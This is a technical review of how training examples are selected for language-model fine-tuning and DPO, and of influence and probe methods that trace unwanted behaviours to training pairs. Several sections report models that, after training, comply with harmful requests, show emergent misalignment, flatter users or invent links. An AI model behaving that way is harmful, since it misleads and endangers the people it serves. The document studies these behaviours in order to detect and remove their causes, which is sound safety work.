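Recovering the ranking did not produce a good training set. The pool had 5,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 5,000 from Dolly, a set of general instructions. The target was GSM8K, represented by 100 validation examples. In all three seeds, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples all came from GSM8K. Most of the selected prompts were also similar in length, at roughly 30 to 66 words.

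The researchers compared this subset with two random subsets and one selected with quotas. The quota subset had 500 examples from each source, spread evenly over four ranges of prompt length and chosen by score within each range. The table gives average accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on ASDiv, another set of mathematics problems, which was not used in the selection. The counts of GSM8K examples cover two of the three seeds.

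| Subset of 1,000 examples | GSM8K examples | GSM8K accuracy | ASDiv accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 and 1,000 | 26.3 | 16.3 |
| Random, matched to those prompt lengths | 772 and 844 | 32.3 | 17.0 |
| Random | 525 and 490 | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Highest scores within quotas, all gradients recomputed | 500 and 500 | 55.3 | 33.9 |
| Highest scores within quotas, old gradients partly reused | 500 and 500 | 51.0 | 31.9 |

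The length-matched subset is meant to test whether the narrow range of prompt lengths caused the damage. It did worse than plain random selection on average, which suggests that length matters, but it did better in one of the three seeds. Matching the lengths also raised the share of GSM8K examples to about 80%, so the control changes both length and source.

The lead over random selection is more convincing when the subset is selected with quotas, even though the study has no random subset drawn under the same quotas. The quotas match the make-up of the pool, in which each source supplies half the examples and the four length ranges hold equal numbers. A plain random subset has almost the same mix on average, so it is a close substitute for the missing control. With all gradients recomputed, the subset with quotas beat the random subset by 13 to 19 points in every seed. Most of this lead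 probably comes from the scores, which work well for choosing useful examples within a source but fail when they are also used to set how much of each source to include.

The right quotas are not obvious in advance. In one seed, raising the GSM8K share from 50% to 70% reduced accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions from 65.5% to 40.0%. This drop is surprisingly large, given that the change added more examples of the target task. Part of it may come from the answer format, because the evaluation requires an exact match within 256 tokens and gives lower accuracies than people usually report for this model.

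The same collapse could happen with preference pairs, although none of these studies tested for it under DPO. LossDiff-IRM is at less risk because it keeps more than half the pool and removes both extremes. A developer who keeps only the top 5% or 10% of pairs should count how many come from each source before training.

### Why random subsets do well

A random subset keeps every part of the pool in roughly its original proportion. If 1% of the pairs concern some rare skill, a random subset of 1,000 contains about 10 of them and almost certainly at least one. Selecting the top-ranked pairs can leave out the whole group if the group's gradients point away from the validation gradient. The average gradient of the selected pairs then differs from the pool's, whereas the average gradient of a random subset equals the pool's in expectation.

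Random selection also tends to reduce duplication. If a developer keeps 10% of the pool at random, both copies of a duplicated preference pair remain about 1% of the time, whereas a ranking usually keeps both or neither. The plateau at half the data in *Rethinking Data Selection* suggests that fine-tuning datasets contain a lot of repetition. When a model can learn the same thing from many examples, most random subsets include enough of them.

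A method that aims for coverage can therefore improve on random selection only slightly. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) tested a method that uses embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) to choose fine-tuning examples that together cover the target. Depending on the embedding, the method averaged 62.9% to 63.7% on three benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for random selection.

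The third advantage of random selection is that mistakes in the validation set cannot affect it. Zhang and colleagues model this by supposing that a share $\eta$ of the validation data is corrupt. The corruption adds an error to each pair's score, with a variance of

$$\tau^2 = \eta^2 \sigma_n^2 \lVert g \rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is the pair's gradient and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise in each direction. If the true scores have variance $\sigma_w^2$, their correlation with the observed scores is

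$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2 + \tau^2}}.$$

They conclude that the top and bottom of the ranking become unreliable and that the middle is safer. The formula supports only part of this. If the scores and errors follow normal distributions with a common $\tau$, a pair's expected true score is $\rho^2$ times as far from the average as its observed score. At a correlation of 0.7, the highest-scoring pairs keep about half their apparent advantage. They are still better than average, so this kind of noise shrinks the lead over random selection without making the middle of the ranking the best choice. Pairs with long gradients are a separate problem because their larger errors make them more likely to reach either extreme by chance.

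Results from the same study are consistent with the shrinkage. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 40% of the validation labels, LossDiff-IRM's lead over random selection on UltraFeedback fell from 9.1 to 4.2 points for Llama and from 5.9 to 2.4 for Qwen. The remaining lead probably comes from the method filtering out outliers.

### Noisy labels and narrow targets

One argument for selection is that random subsets do well only when the pool is clean and the target is broad. A random subset has, on average, the same share of wrong labels as the pool, and human preference data can contain many. If the target is narrow, most randomly chosen pairs may also be irrelevant to it.

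The DPO results partly fit the argument about noise. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, the same judge labels the pairs and measures success, so no labels are wrong by the evaluation's standard, and selection did not help. UltraFeedback's fixed labels come from a different judge than the one in the final evaluation, and LossDiff-IRM has a large lead there. But the lead could also come from the method or the fixed pool, and the LESS results don't fit the argument. Random selection usually beat LESS on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues, which should be noisy. However, LESS had little chance of finding wrong labels because its scores ignored the rejected responses. Adding known shares of wrong labels to one training pool and comparing both methods at each share would test the argument directly.

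The argument about narrow targets has less support. LossDiff-IRM has its large lead on general chat quality, a broad target. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, the target was a single mathematics benchmark and half the pool was unrelated to it, yet the highest-scoring examples did much worse than random ones. The scores helped only after the quotas forced half the subset to come from the unrelated source.

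Liu and colleagues tested LESS in specialised fields, where it beat random selection in 26 of 27 comparisons across three models, three fields and three measures of overlap with reference answers. The training examples for each field came from the same dataset as the test questions, so even a random subset was relevant to the test questions. The results therefore show that LESS can improve on random selection within a field, but not that it can pick out examples from that field in a mixed pool.

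The size of the gain also depends on the measure. LESS beat random selection by an average of 1.2 points on ROUGE-L and 4.5 on METEOR. METEOR gives more credit for including the words of the reference answer, so it tends to reward longer responses. Selecting by perplexity achieved much of the same gain without computing gradients, beating random selection by 1.0 points on ROUGE-L and 3.8 on METEOR.

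The advantage over random selection may depend more on the size of the subset than on the breadth of the target. In *LESSER*, most of this advantage came from the smallest subsets. A small random subset has few examples relevant to any one task, so careful selection can help more.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test needs several random subsets. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, the three models trained on random subsets scored 52.9%, 28.2% and 35.5% on GSM8K. Retraining on an identical subset gave a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the choice of pool and subset probably accounts for much of the difference. With only one random subset, the study's conclusion could have depended on which one was drawn. Drawing the selected and random subsets from the same pool and training on them with the same seed helps, because pool effects then partly cancel. The subset selected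 with quotas beat its random counterpart by a similar amount each time, even though both scores varied widely. The warm-up run and the validation examples should also change between repeats, since the selected subset depends on them.

Some of the random subsets should have the same mix of sources and lengths as the selected subset. For DPO, this means matching the lengths of both the chosen and the rejected responses, because the longer response can dominate the gradient. Plain random subsets are still necessary. If a method beats the plain subsets but only ties with the matched ones, its advantage comes from the mix of sources and lengths, which a developer could reproduce without computing gradients for individual pairs.

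Random selection should also get the same total compute. Suppose a developer keeps 10% of the pool and trains on it for two epochs, updating all the weights. This takes as much compute as 0.2 epochs on the whole pool. Scoring the pool with LESS at one checkpoint adds the equivalent of about 0.8 epochs, not counting the warm-up. With the same total compute, the developer could train on a random half of the pool for two epochs. More data can make a model worse, so the random baseline should be allowed a smaller subset, with the size chosen on separate development data. The selection method's thresholds and quotas should be chosen the same way. In online DPO, random selection could run about 20 cycles in the time APL takes to run one.

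Finally, the test should measure the target with examples and a judge that had no part in the selection. ASDiv meets this requirement reasonably well for mathematics, and the subset with quotas kept a 9-point lead on it. A preference study could use human comparisons or a judge from a different model family, along with general benchmarks to catch failures such as empty responses. None of the DPO comparisons in the table allows random selection extra compute to match what scoring uses, so even the large lead of LossDiff-IRM was measured at equal subset size rather than equal total compute.

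## Removing the pairs blamed for an unwanted behaviour

Influence scores can also help developers find the preference pairs that caused an unwanted behaviour in a model trained with DPO. The validation set then consists of examples of that behaviour, so developers remove the pairs with the highest scores. If the scores are right, retraining without those pairs should weaken the behaviour more than retraining without the same number of random pairs.

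### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, describes an accidental fault in OLMo 2 7B. This open model has public checkpoints from before and after DPO. Before DPO, it refused a range of harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but often complied when they came with an instruction about format, such as a word limit. The researchers measured this behaviour by generating 100 responses to each of 120 prompts from real conversations and using GPT-5-mini to judge them.

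They ranked the training pairs by activations, the internal values that a model computes as it processes text. Let $h(x, y)$ be the SFT model's activation at layer 20, averaged over the response $y$ to prompt $x$. The researchers found 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model sometimes complied, and averaged the difference between the two models' responses:

$$b = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{k=1}^{150} \left[ h(x_k, y_k^{\text{DPO}}) - h(x_k, y_k^{\text{SFT}}) \right]$$

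The score of a training pair compares this direction with the difference between the pair's own responses:

$$\text{score}(d) = \cos\big( b, \; h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l) \big)$$

This score has the same form as gradient similarity under DPO, with activations in place of gradients. A pair scores highly if its chosen response differs from its rejected one in the same way that the DPO model's answers differ from the SFT model's. A direction used this way is called a probe. Adding $b$ to the SFT model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the formatting instruction was present. This is good evidence that the probe represents this particular behaviour rather than harmful content in general.

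In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused. The five lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern. Xiao and Aranguri then edited the set of 378,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the training data | Relative fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
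| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

The 30,000 pairs are 8% of the data, so removing the same number at random would remove only about 8% of the responsible pairs. The 63% reduction is therefore strong evidence that the ranking finds pairs that cause the behaviour.

To first order, swapping a pair's labels should have twice the effect of removing it, because the pair then trains the model in the opposite direction. The actual gain over removal was much smaller, partly because a rate cannot fall by more than 100%. Swapping trains the model to prefer refusals, which would reduce compliance whether or not the original labels were mistakes. The content of the pairs is therefore better evidence of mislabelling than the success of swapping, which Xiao and Aranguri take as a sign that many of the pairs are mislabelled.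 GPT-4o graded the responses against a rubric, and a compliant response could easily outscore a refusal.

The third change was much larger than the other two. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and if they contributed equally, dropping four of them removes about 37% of the pairs. The researchers also tried four ways of choosing which models to drop, and each picked a different set. Dropping four source models at random would be a fair baseline.

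Filtering had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following, while swapping slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

### The comparison with LESS, and the cost

The gradient method in this comparison was LESS. Xiao and Aranguri followed its original recipe but computed gradients of the DPO loss. The validation set used the same 150 prompts as the probe, each with a harmful response as chosen and a harmless one as rejected. This is a fairer test of LESS than the BALIGN experiments, because those ignored the rejected responses.

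LESS also reduced the behaviour, as did ranking by an LLM judge that compared the toxicity of the two responses. Both reduced it more than the probe did at the smallest removal size, but the probe reduced it more at 30,000 pairs. LESS may therefore be as good as the probe at finding the very worst pairs but worse further down the ranking. One possible reason is that compliant answers are usually much longer than refusals and so dominate the gradient difference. The probe avoids this by averaging over each response before taking the difference.

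Scoring the full dataset took about 12 H100-hours with the probe (\$30) and 128 with LESS (\$320), while the judge cost \$500 in fees. The claimed tenfold saving is based on these figures, which exclude the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers started with 8,000, sampled 100 responses to each from two checkpoints, with and without the formatting instruction, and had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million responses. The judge's ranking needed only 756,000 scores, so at the same price per response the search would have cost about \$2,100.

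LESS used the same prompts, so the search adds the same cost to both methods. The probe still saves \$290, but this cuts the total by only about an eighth. The judge does not require these prompts and would have been the cheapest of the three. A developer who already has examples of the behaviour could skip the search, and the tenfold figure would then be about right.

### Replacing test examples with a direction

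In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) link probes and influence functions theoretically. They argue that a test example defines a behaviour poorly because its gradient also reflects incidental wording. In one case, the test response was violent advice that happened to mention identity checks and privacy law, and ordinary influence functions linked it to training examples about legal terms and tax relief.

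Their remedy is to replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of an internal direction. Let $a(x)$ be the activation at some layer and $v$ a direction that represents a concept, such as malice. The quantity of interest is then $v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})$, which measures how strongly the concept is present. With signs chosen so that a positive score means training on $d$ strengthens the concept, the influence is

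$$\text{score}(d) = -\nabla_\theta \big( v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}}) \big)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(d).$$

A probe score follows from three simplifications. The first replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the score becomes

$$-v^\top J_{\text{test}} J_d^\top \nabla_a \ell(d),$$

where each $J$ contains the derivatives of the activation with respect to the model's parameters. The second replaces the product $J_{\text{test}} J_d^\top$ with the identity, which leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a \ell(d)$. This is the extent to which the loss on $d$ pulls the activation towards the concept. The third replaces that pull with the difference between the activation for the training response $y$ and the activation for the model's own response $y'$:

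$$\text{score}(d) \approx v \cdot \left[ a(x, y) - a(x, y') \right]$$

Replacing $y'$ with a pair's rejected response gives the ranking that Xiao and Aranguri used, apart from the normalization. Calling such scores first-order approximations, as Kowal and colleagues do, overstates their rigour, because the second step assumes that an update on one example shifts the activations of every other example in the same way, and the third is closer to an analogy than an expansion. The case for probes therefore depends on experiments.

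Those experiments used SFT on datasets in which half the examples were benign and half were bad, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Training on bad examples from a narrow domain can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Removing the examples with the highest Concept Influence scores reduced emergent misalignment more than removing those picked by ordinary influence functions. The simple probes did well when the bad examples resembled the test questions but became unreliable when the two were very different, and the simplest probe sometimes failed completely on mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes.

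Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, excluding the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The activation difference took 142 seconds, and a version that leaves out the model's own response took 57.

Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a real conversation dataset in which 2% to 3% of the data is toxic. Training on the full dataset raised a judge's score for malice from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and the score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that the simplest probe rated safest gave a malice score of 0.8 and the same benchmark score of 67. Some of the reduction in malice would probably come from using any small subset, since the malice score rose with the amount of training data.

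### Attribution without retraining

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) had earlier used gradients to explain side effects of DPO. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, first with SFT and then with either DPO or reinforcement learning. Averaged over the models and both methods, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Recognition of immoral actions improved by 31%, and toxicity hardly changed. Most of the change in stereotyping and truthfulness came from SFT, while most of the privacy leakage came from the DPO or reinforcement learning stage.

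To attribute these changes to training pairs, they adapted DataInf in three ways. First, because they had trained all the weights, they factorized the weight changes into LoRA form, for which DataInf is more accurate. Second, they replaced single examples with preference pairs, using the model's responses from before and after a training stage as the evaluation pairs. Third, they used each stage's own loss, such as the DPO loss for DPO. They justify the method by calling these losses convex, but the DPO loss is convex only in the margin, not in a neural network's parameters.

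Li and colleagues then divided each pair's score by the largest absolute score in the dataset and averaged the results. Most of the averages were positive. They treat this as a check on the method because it means that the typical training pair pushed in the direction of the observed change. But the evaluation pairs record what training did to the model, so the training gradients should point that way on average for almost any dataset. Li and colleagues also read a small average as a sign that a few pairs drive the change, but it could equally mean that positive and negative scores cancel out.

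The researchers picked individual pairs that looked harmful to them, and the scores mostly matched their judgement. They suggest removing such pairs but did not retrain the model without them. The study is an early demonstration that DataInf can be computed for DPO, but it gives little evidence that DataInf identifies the pairs responsible for the unwanted behaviour.

### Predictive data debugging

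All these methods start from a known behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead try to discover what a preference dataset will teach before anyone trains on it. They pass the pairs through the SFT model and use a sparse autoencoder to break its activations down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They then group features that tend to occur together, and group pairs whose responses are about similar things.

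For pair $i$ and feature group $m$, let $u_{i,m}$ be the share of features in the group that appear only in the chosen response, minus the share that appear only in the rejected one. The signal for a group of pairs $B_k$ is then

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \underset{i \in B_k}{\text{mean}} \; u_{i,m} - \underset{i \notin B_k}{\text{mean}} \; u_{i,m}.$$

Subtracting the second average removes dataset-wide trends, such as longer chosen responses. A large positive value predicts that DPO will strengthen the concept in that context. Like the probe score, this measure compares chosen with rejected responses and needs no gradients.

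The researchers tested the predictions on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the set of about 260,000 pairs used for Olmo 3. The predicted feature changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes after DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version, which looks for effects on particular kinds of prompt, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of those prompt groups contain only about 260 pairs each, or 0.1% of the data, so a weaker result is unsurprising. Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar prompts would be harder than this test, because the test prompts also came from Dolci and the researchers used the same features to measure both the predicted and actual changes.

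One prediction was that training on Dolci would weaken the model's refusals of unsafe requests, and it did. Refusals also weakened in other models of up to 70 billion parameters, though Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* notes that the largest was trained on a different dataset, Tulu 3. In many of the responsible pairs, the preferred response accepts a fictional setting as an excuse to comply. Ai2 (2026), which built Dolci and the OLMo models, says this work traced part of the regression to individual pairs.

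Bhalla and colleagues compared filtering such pairs with reward shaping, which keeps the pairs but subtracts a concept's score $s$ from the reward:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \, s(x, y)$$

Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can at best stop the data from teaching a behaviour, whereas reward shaping with a large $\lambda$ can push the model towards the opposite behaviour.

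Behaviours tied to particular prompts were harder to remove. DPO led the model to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound physics questions, name the benchmark a question came from, write a peculiar kind of fan fiction, and invent links to resources on sensitive topics. The best intervention reduced these behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links, and the model still produced some of those.

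In the fan fiction case, the researchers removed the matching pairs by searching for text patterns, but DPO still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. Their explanation is that the model had already learned the behaviour, and that other DPO pairs amplified it along with related behaviours.

### When removal works no better than chance

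Rosser and Lee (2026) had the same difficulty on a larger scale with SFT. They took OLMo 3 7B before any post-training and fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, 1% of its SFT dataset. They studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, a liberal political lean and refusal. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC, a probe, activation differences and an LLM judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

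Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal reliably reduced more than random removal did. The failure to reduce phrases like "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising, because only about 0.2% of the examples contain one. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of responses with bold text.

Rosser and Lee ran a control experiment to test whether the methods could work at all. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and measured emergent misalignment after retraining.

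| Removal method | Bad examples left | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known source labels | 0 | 0% |

EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 points, which is within sampling error with 800 responses per model. Its failure on the seven behaviours is therefore weak evidence about those behaviours. The probe and the judge passed the control, so their failures are stronger evidence. The table also shows that the number of bad examples left in the data is a poor predictor of misalignment. Ranking by activation differences left more bad examples than EK-FAC did, but resulted in only half as much misalignment.

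### Traits the model already had

Rosser and Lee suggest that SFT mainly prompts the model to act as an assistant, and that most of these behaviours come with that role rather than being taught by SFT. The model has already seen instruction data and reasoning traces in an earlier stage, and almost any chat data could prompt it in this way. In support of this, training on coding problems alone also produced the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. It produced less bold text and less validation of feelings, and did not increase refusal. Refusal returned when they added the examples that the judge and probe had linked to it to the coding data.

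Part of the difference between the models before and after SFT came from the earlier model often failing to give a usable answer, rather than from the behaviours themselves. Starting this model's reasoning with "Okay", or counting only usable answers, brought it closer to the SFT model on every behaviour except refusal, which the opening word did not increase.

This explanation does not account for validating feelings, which SFT did seem to teach but filtering did not remove. When Rosser and Lee started from an earlier checkpoint that had seen much less assistant-like data, filtering worked better, as their explanation predicts, but the improvement was modest. Their experiments also do not rule out an alternative they mention, that SFT does teach the behaviours, through faint signals spread over all the examples.

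The set-up has weaknesses too. The short training run gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model, so some scores may reflect how well a run produced an assistant. One run failed to turn the model into an assistant, which made it look as though a probe had successfully removed references to ethical frameworks. The judge also had odd instructions to ignore the topic of each example and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. Removing every example that contains the validating phrase would be a more direct test.

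### Graded influence in bad advice

A later SFT study gives a better picture of EK-FAC. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples, all of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked most influential lowered this rate to about 40%, and removing the lowest-ranked 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing examples at random barely changed the rate. Each figure is based on 12 training runs, so these modest differences are more reliable than single-run results. Gradient cosine similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC.

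EK-FAC may have done better here because the two studies defined their targets differently. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each test question and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its alignment score was from the average for that question. Answers above and below that average then count in opposite directions, and whatever their gradients share tends to cancel, much as it does in a preference pair.

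They also trained models on separate tenths of the data, ordered by influence. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points below. Influence therefore varied gradually across the whole dataset. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. Removing the top 20% achieved so little because the remaining examples were still far more than enough to teach the behaviour.

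### Few pairs or the whole dataset

Removal has worked best on refusals, in the DPO data of OLMo 2 and the SFT data of OLMo 3. In the DPO case, the responsible pairs contrast a compliant response with a refusal, so the behaviour is the main difference between the two responses and a score can detect it. The coding-only run suggests that the rest of the data has little effect on refusals. Under those conditions, a behaviour can depend on a small part of the dataset, though in OLMo 2 that part was still 30,000 pairs, and over a third of the behaviour remained after they were removed.

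Removal is likely to fail when the model had the behaviour before this stage of training, when many unrelated examples bring it out, or when a small fraction of the bad examples is enough to teach it. Accurate scores do not help much in any of these cases. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses may make removal easier under DPO than under SFT. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted formatting under DPO, for example, removing the relevant tokens brought the rates of bold text and similar features most of the way back to their levels before DPO. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, and the formatting the SFT model already used remained.

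Before scoring the pairs, a developer can check whether removing some of them is likely to work. This takes two measurements of the behaviour, one in the model before DPO and one after running DPO on unrelated pairs. If the behaviour appears in either case, the examples responsible are probably in an earlier training stage or spread too widely to remove.

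## Whether selections transfer between models

A developer can save a lot of compute by scoring preference pairs with a small proxy model, and could reuse the scores for every later model that trains on the same pool. This is worthwhile only if the pairs selected with the proxy also suit the model that trains on them.

Claims that a selection "transfers" can mean three different things:

- **Agreement:** the two models rank the pairs similarly.
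- **Improvement:** the final model gets better when it trains on the proxy's selection.
- **Advantage over random selection:** the final model does better with the proxy's selection than with a random subset of the same size.

LESSER and LESS chose mostly different SFT examples but trained similarly good models, so selections don't have to agree to be useful. Two models could also agree on top-scoring examples that train both of them badly. Computing the scores is therefore worthwhile only if the selected examples train a better model than randomly selected ones.

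### Selecting SFT data with another model

Xia and colleagues tested transfer for SFT by using Llama-2-7B to select 5% of their pool, then training Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on that subset. The table gives benchmark scores, and those for models trained on subsets are averages over three seeds.

| Final model and benchmark | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | Chosen by Llama-2-7B | Chosen by the final model | All data |
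|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, TyDi QA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B, TyDi QA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

Llama-2-7B's selection beat random selection in all six rows, by an average of 2.6 points, slightly more than the 2.1-point lead of the final models' own selections. On MMLU, however, both models did worse than before fine-tuning, even though the selection still beat random.

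The compute savings in this test were modest. Scoring with a 7B model roughly halves the compute needed to score pairs for a 13B model. For Mistral-7B, it saves compute only if the developer has already stored the gradients.

Xia and colleagues expect selections to transfer when the dot products between examples' gradients are roughly equal in the two models, and they take these results as support. But the results are benchmark scores, which can be good even when two methods select different examples. Testing this explanation would require comparing the dot products in the two models.

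A second experiment used much smaller proxies from the Pythia family. It had only one seed and one target, TyDi QA, with nine validation examples.

| Final model | Random 5% | Chosen by Pythia-14M | Chosen by Pythia-410M | Chosen by Pythia-1B | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 12.3 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 13.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.9 | 35.5 |
| Pythia-12B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 32.6 | 33.2 |
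| Llama-2-7B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 54.0 |

Data selected with Pythia-1B gave Pythia-6.9B a lead of 3.7 points over random selection. The lead for Pythia-12B was 17.7 points, but the smaller figure is probably a better guide. The 12B model trained on random data scored far below the 6.9B model and even below its own 17.4 before fine-tuning, so something may have gone wrong in that run. Data selected with the 14M model gave the 6.9B model exactly the same score as random data, although Xia and colleagues also call the 14M model an effective selector.

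Selections made with Pythia models failed to transfer to Llama-2-7B. Selection with the 14M model scored 4 points below random selection, and the best Pythia selection beat random by only 0.3 points, compared with 3.5 for selection with Llama-2-7B itself. Xia and colleagues suggest that transfer becomes unpredictable when two models differ greatly in capability. That would fit the successful transfer from Llama to Mistral, which belong to different families but are similarly capable. But the Pythia models were also much smaller than Llama-2-7B, so a test with Pythia-6.9B as the proxy would help separate the effects of size and family.

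### Building a proxy from the final model

A developer could also make a proxy by compressing the final model. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes IPROX, which does this in two stages.

The first stage replaces each large weight matrix $W$ with a product of two thin matrices, $\hat W = AB$. The standard way to choose them, singular value decomposition (SVD), minimizes the error in the weights. In a small test network, this kept the loss fairly stable under light compression, but the ranking of examples by influence deteriorated much faster. IPROX therefore gives more weight to errors that affect the loss. If a layer has input $h$ and error signal $\delta$, changing its weights by $E$ changes an example's loss by about $\delta^\top E h$. With an independence assumption like the one in EK-FAC, keeping the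 average square of this change small means minimizing

$$\left\lVert C_\delta^{1/2} \, (W - \hat W) \, C_h^{1/2} \right\rVert_F^2,$$

where $C_h$ is the average of $h h^\top$, $C_\delta$ is the average of $\delta \delta^\top$, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. IPROX applies SVD to the weighted matrix $C_\delta^{1/2} W C_h^{1/2}$, keeps the largest components and then undoes the weighting.

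Chen and colleagues prove that the average change in influence is at most a constant times the root mean square of the loss change. The proof relies on smoothness assumptions because a change in weights can alter an example's gradient without changing its loss.

The second stage trains the compressed model to reproduce the original's gradients. If $G$ is the original model's gradient for $W$, the chain rule gives the gradients that $A$ and $B$ should have:

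$$\nabla_A L \approx G B^\top, \qquad \nabla_B L \approx A^\top G.$$

A second loss term keeps the proxy's output probabilities close to the original's. Together, both stages use 1% of the pool, or about 150 examples from Dolly, the instruction dataset in the main experiments.

Chen and colleagues tested IPROX on SFT only. They used each proxy to score Dolly examples by gradient similarity, then trained the final model on the top 5%. The table gives average scores on MMLU, BBH and TyDi QA, with the size of each proxy in parentheses.

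| Final model | Chosen by a small model from the same family | Chosen by the smallest IPROX proxy | Chosen by the largest IPROX proxy | Chosen by the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) | 48.97 (2.5B) | 49.05 |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) | 47.06 (3B) | 45.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) | 65.32 (3.1B) | 64.69 |
| Qwen2-7B | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) | 61.62 (5.8B) | 61.22 |

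Every IPROX proxy did better than the ready-made small model, but the proxy was the smaller model only for Qwen3-4B, where it led by 0.4 points. For Llama, the smallest proxy led by 0.2 points. The paper lists two TyDi QA scores for that proxy, 39.04 and 39.79, and the difference is large enough to more than double the lead. About 70% of the largest proxies' gains came from TyDi QA, which again had nine validation examples.

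In three of the four cases, the largest proxy also selected better data than the final model did for itself. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that smaller models sometimes select data that generalizes better. The result is awkward for a method designed to preserve the final model's influence scores, because reproducing those scores more closely need not give better training data. The main comparison also has no random subset, so it shows whether one proxy is better than another, but not whether either is worth the compute it requires.

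For Llama3.2-3B, computing influence took about 90 minutes with the full model and 40 with the 1B model. IPROX took 43 to 51 minutes, including 5 to 7 to build the proxy, which is 43% to 52% less time than with the full model. The developer must still warm up the full model first, because IPROX compresses the warmed-up version.

Shrinking the proxy further would be difficult. Chen and colleagues leave the embedding and output layers uncompressed, and they cite evidence that quality drops sharply when the rank falls below about a tenth of the original. Removing 70% of a 70B model's weights would still leave a proxy of at least 21B. A ready-made 1B model would take far less compute, and a developer could use it for several final models.

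### Why DPO scores may transfer less well

Under DPO, a pair's score depends on its margin, which varies with the reference model and with what the model has learned since training began. Suppose the proxy has already learned a pair and gives it a margin of 2, while the final model still ranks it the wrong way round, with a margin of −2. The pair's weight is then 0.12 in the proxy and 0.88 in the final model. Scoring pairs before training avoids this mismatch, but the scores then don't reflect how difficult each pair is.

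Wu and colleagues found that even a single model's rankings can change quickly when they re-scored pairs for SAGE. Zhang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation between a pair's margin and its influence fell from 0.67 early in training to 0.06 after five epochs. A proxy model could therefore give misleading scores just because it has trained for longer than the final model.

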